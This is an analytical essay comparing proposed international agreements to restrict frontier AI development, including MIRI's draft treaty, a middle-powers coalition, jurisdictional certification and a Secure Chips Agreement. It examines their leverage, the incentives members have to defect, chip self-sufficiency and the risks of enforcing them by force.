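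Amadori and colleagues propose a coalition of middle powers that would press all other states to accept verification rules like those in MIRI's draft. They want middle powers to stop depending on a superpower's goodwill. Middle powers usually ally themselves with the likely winner of the AI race and hope that it respects their sovereignty, a choice the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager". Even a generous winner couldn't protect them if it lost control of its AI.

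One draft agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. The European Union and India together would just about meet both conditions. Rich democracies would struggle to meet the population condition on their own, because the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada, South Korea and Australia have almost a third of the world's output but less than a tenth of its people. India, whose membership would be the easiest way to meet that condition, already cooperates with the United States on AI supply chains.

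From the start, members would control exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of non-members' AI services. As an outside state's research crossed successive agreed red lines, members would tighten their export controls, then impose targeted sanctions, then impose a broad embargo, and finally cut that state off from their economies completely. In extreme cases, they could treat the research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence. All members would act together at each step, so that the target could predict the penalty and couldn't direct its retaliation at whichever member had moved first.

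### What leverage the coalition would have

The coalition's strongest leverage would be over the chip supply chain. If the Netherlands joined, it could stop ASML from selling and servicing the lithography machines that American developers' suppliers depend on. Existing factories could keep running for a while, though, and China would lose less because it already can't buy the most advanced machines. Taiwan and South Korea could do more damage, but they are unlikely to risk losing American protection.

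The United States has plenty of leverage of its own. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* notes that American export rules cover some chip-making equipment that other countries make with American technology. It also describes a June 2026 US directive that required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. A country whose companies and public services rely on American AI might fear losing access to it more than American companies would fear losing that country's business. The coalition couldn't easily replace American AI either, since Brookings doesn't think any group of middle powers could match the superpowers' spending.

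The coalition can also use access to its market as leverage. The condition used for the Montreal Protocol's trade ban shows how this might work when applied to a superpower. Suppose a superpower would lose 10 if it could trade with nobody. It would lose 6 by giving up the AI race while its rival kept racing, but only 4 if its rival had stopped too.

| Coalition's share of the market | What the rival is doing | Loss from staying out | Cost of joining |
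|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Racing | 2 | 6 |
| 50% | Racing | 5 | 6 |
| 70% | Has joined | 7 | 4 |

Once one superpower joins, the other has good reason to follow, because the trade ban hurts more and joining costs less. Amadori and colleagues expect something like this, since each superpower could badly weaken the other by joining the coalition. But with these invented figures, the first superpower to join would lose by doing so, even if the coalition already had half the market. It would need a payment, a larger coalition or an assurance that its rival would join at the same time. If the two superpowers could give each other that assurance, they might not need the middle powers to bring them together.

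The proposal also works best if governments adopt it early, when they have less evidence of the danger. One reader objected that leaders in Washington or Beijing who thought superintelligence was two to five years away would accept enormous economic costs for a chance at a decisive advantage. The proposal largely concedes this, and includes a right of self-defence because even full economic isolation might fail by then. One of its authors added that economic pressure could at least slow the superpowers' programmes while middle powers strengthened their military deterrence.

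### Pressing members one by one

The same reader also objected that the United States wouldn't have to confront the coalition as a whole. Members are supposed to share the cost of retaliation, but Washington could negotiate with each one separately and make it attractive to leave early.

Suppose the coalition has 20 members and each loses 2 from American retaliation. The United States offers to stop retaliating against any member that leaves and adds a trade deal worth 1. A member that expects the others to carry on without it gains 3 by leaving, so it will stay only if the penalty for leaving is greater than 3. If each remaining member can impose a penalty of 0.2, the first to leave would face a total penalty of 3.8 from the other 19, so no member has reason to go first. But each departure lowers the penalty for the next by 0.2. If the United States wins over five members anyway, perhaps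 because their governments have changed, a sixth would face a penalty of only 2.8 and would gain by leaving.

A coauthor acknowledged that the first version of the proposal hadn't addressed this point and suggested very heavy penalties for defecting. In the example, doubling the penalty would keep the coalition together until about a dozen members had left. But heavy penalties bring back the problem Barrett found in climate treaties, because a state that fears it may need to leave can avoid the penalty by never joining. They would also require members to punish a friendly country for giving in to pressure they face themselves.

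The proposal's more fundamental answer was that the coalition needs governments that are deeply worried about superintelligence. Some might fear extinction, and others a world permanently run by the United States and China. A government that expects to lose its independence if the race continues won't be tempted by lower tariffs. This is probably right, but it means the penalties matter less than how many governments are this worried and how long they stay worried after an election.

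Forethought, a research organisation, instead advises middle powers to secure access to frontier AI and keep their bargaining power by building factories, robots and semiconductors, which powerful AI will need. It also advises those with nuclear weapons to maintain the ability to retaliate with them, and wants middle powers to try to ensure that any superintelligence refuses to crush middle powers. A government following this advice would find it hard to join an embargo against the country whose models it wanted to use.

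### Certifying regulation instead of banning training

The milder designs require less of both members and outsiders. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel et al., 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would check whether each state regulates its AI developers to an agreed standard and would certify whole jurisdictions rather than individual companies. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also stop exporting specialised chips to them.

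Basing the ban on country of origin avoids the detection problem that defeated the Montreal Protocol's planned ban on goods made with CFCs. Nobody can tell by looking at a car whether AI helped to design it, but customs officers know which country it came from. However, if most companies in a large economy use AI, a strict reading would ban most of its exports, and few governments would stop buying from China or the United States over a failed audit. The design also covers only civilian AI, so a military project could continue in a certified state.

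Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a narrower restriction. An international agency would inspect countries' regulation of frontier AI, and under a Secure Chips Agreement only countries that passed could import the most advanced chips. Governments would begin with a registry that gives each chip an identity number, then add custody records and random audits, and later build security features into the chips. Belfield thinks this could be easier than controlling nuclear technology. Each of the goods covered by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates nuclear export controls, has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three.

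A country with certified regulation could still train frontier models under either design. Members would therefore give up much less than under a ban and have less reason to leave. They could also keep developing methods that outsiders could copy. Whether this reduces the danger depends on the regulators. In Belfield's plan, regulators could eventually refuse permission for a training run unless they were satisfied that the risks were low. This would target reckless developers more directly than a limit on total compute.

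The Secure Chips Agreement would lift the ban on chip imports for China if it were certified. Under current American export controls, China can't get unrestricted access to the best chips by improving its safety rules, because Washington is worried about China's military and economic power as well as about accidents. The agreement would give China a reason to accept inspections, but the United States would have to sell its main rival the chips it has spent four years trying to withhold.

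### The four designs compared

| Design | Who must join first | What outsiders lose | What they are offered | If a large outsider refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | The United States and China | AI chips, chip-making equipment and easy access to other advanced chips | Supervised use of chips, technical help and shared computing | Sanctions, then sabotage or limited military action |
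| Middle-powers proposal | States with 20% of world output and population | Members' AI exports, and AI sales to members | An end to penalties, and pressure on their rivals | Embargo, isolation and possibly force |
| Jurisdictional certification | No named state, but large markets matter most | Sales of goods made with AI, and possibly chip imports | Trade with members in return for adequate regulation | Members must ban a large share of trade or make exceptions |
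| Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement | The main chip suppliers, especially the United States and its allies | Imports of advanced chips | Chips in return for certified regulation | It relies on smuggling and its own chip industry |

Of the four proposals, only MIRI's draft includes both of the largest AI powers from the start, so the states outside it are comparatively weak. This makes it the most likely to control outsiders, but probably also the hardest to start. The middle-powers proposal could start sooner, but its members would then have to coerce the two states best able to resist.

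### Would exclusion lead outsiders to make their own chips?

A state that can't buy chips has a reason to make them. Under MIRI's draft, that reason would be stronger than under today's export controls, because outsiders would also need permission to buy the ordinary chips used in cars and appliances. A government with no plans for frontier AI might build a chip industry to protect its other industries.

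MIRI argues that if the United States, China and their close allies all joined, no other country would have a realistic chance of making the most advanced AI chips. China's experience supports this. Despite a huge market and generous state funding, it still makes far slower chips than Nvidia. An outsider such as Brazil would probably need decades to catch up. MIRI also expects outsiders' existing chips to wear out or become obsolete.

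The reply is much weaker if China is the outsider. ChinaTalk's estimates imply that Chinese companies had access to about 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China at the end of 2025. If a quarter of that stock failed each year without replacement, about 420,000 would remain after five years. At the speeds assumed earlier, those could still complete a run of 10²⁷ operations in about 70 days. In practice, China would also keep making new chips.

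MIRI's draft could also make it easier for outsiders to catch up. It restricts members' research into better AI chips and better ways of making them, because improved chips would be easier to hide. An outsider trying to build its own supply chain would therefore be catching up with an industry that had agreed to stop advancing. The outsider also wouldn't need the best chips. If its chips were a tenth as fast as an H100, it could use ten times as many, though they would use more electricity and need a site that satellites would find more easily.

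*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that algorithmic improvements will probably let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run, even if states accept the necessary monitoring. The compute needed for a given capability has recently fallen to a third of its previous level each year. At that rate, a training run that now takes 10²⁷ operations would take about 1.4 × 10²⁴ after six years, which a thousand H100-equivalents could complete in 16 days at full speed. Progress would presumably slow if members banned most of the research. If the compute needed fell by only a third each year, rather than by two-thirds, the same reduction would take about 16 years. Chip controls would then work for much longer, but members would still need a plan for when they stopped working.

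### Could enforcement cause a war?

MIRI's draft is unusually explicit about the use of force. Article XII lets any party with credible evidence that a state, whether a member or not, is developing superintelligence or is about to start take "Protective Actions" against it. These could include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. Except in emergencies, parties must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. They must also limit harm to civilians and state publicly what would make them stop, and they may not use the action to take territory or change a government.

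The draft defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, but it also treats any unauthorised development above its training limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. This would include an outsider training an ordinary chatbot with 2 × 10²⁴ operations, less than DeepSeek used for its V3 model in 2024. The requirement that force be necessary and proportionate should protect the outsider, but each party decides for itself when to act, and the Executive Council reviews the action afterwards. Since the council works by consensus, the United States or China could probably block a finding against itself.

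MIRI presents these provisions as a way to avoid war. In its view, governments that understood the danger might attack a foreign AI project whether or not a treaty allowed it, and the agreement gives them inspections, dispute resolution and sanctions to try first. The draft's commentary adds that an explicit threat deters better, because a government is less likely to pay for a data centre it expects others to destroy.

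This argument is strongest for relations between members. American and Chinese inspectors could check each other's data centres, so neither government would have to guess what the other was doing. Outsiders haven't agreed to inspections, so members would have to judge them mainly from satellite images, intercepted messages and informants. Suppose outsiders have 50 large data centres, and one of them is doing a prohibited training run. If intelligence agencies have a 90% chance of suspecting that site and a 5% chance of suspecting each of the other 49, they would have on average 0.9 correct suspicions and 2.45 false ones, so only about 27% of their suspicions would be correct.

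The historical examples in MIRI's report include the cyberattack that damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, the June 2025 air strikes on Iran, and the 1998 bombing of Iraq after it obstructed weapons inspectors. The report doesn't discuss the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the United States and its allies justified with claims about weapons stockpiles that turned out not to exist. Attacks can also lead a state to pursue its programme in secret. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq put more money and people into a secret effort to build nuclear weapons.

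None of those targets could retaliate with nuclear weapons. If the United States and China led the coalition, seven other nuclear-armed states might stay outside it, including Russia and India. Under the middle-powers proposal, the likely targets would be the United States and China. Their governments would probably doubt that the coalition would use force, so the threat wouldn't deter them. If they did believe it, they might attack first or hurry to finish before the coalition could act.

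Members also cannot make such attacks legal by agreeing among themselves, because the UN Charter overrides other treaties. The Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments also accept self-defence against an imminent attack, but it is doubtful whether a training run would count as one. Members can promise not to retaliate against one another's Protective Actions, but a state that never joined would keep its right to defend itself, and its allies could help.

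MIRI's report suggests a less dangerous arrangement for Taiwan, which couldn't easily join as a state. Taiwan isn't a party to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and accepts international inspections. It could treat an AI agreement the same way. If members offered the same arrangement to any outsider that opened its data centres to inspectors, a government could show it was obeying the limits without formally accepting a treaty run by Washington and Beijing.
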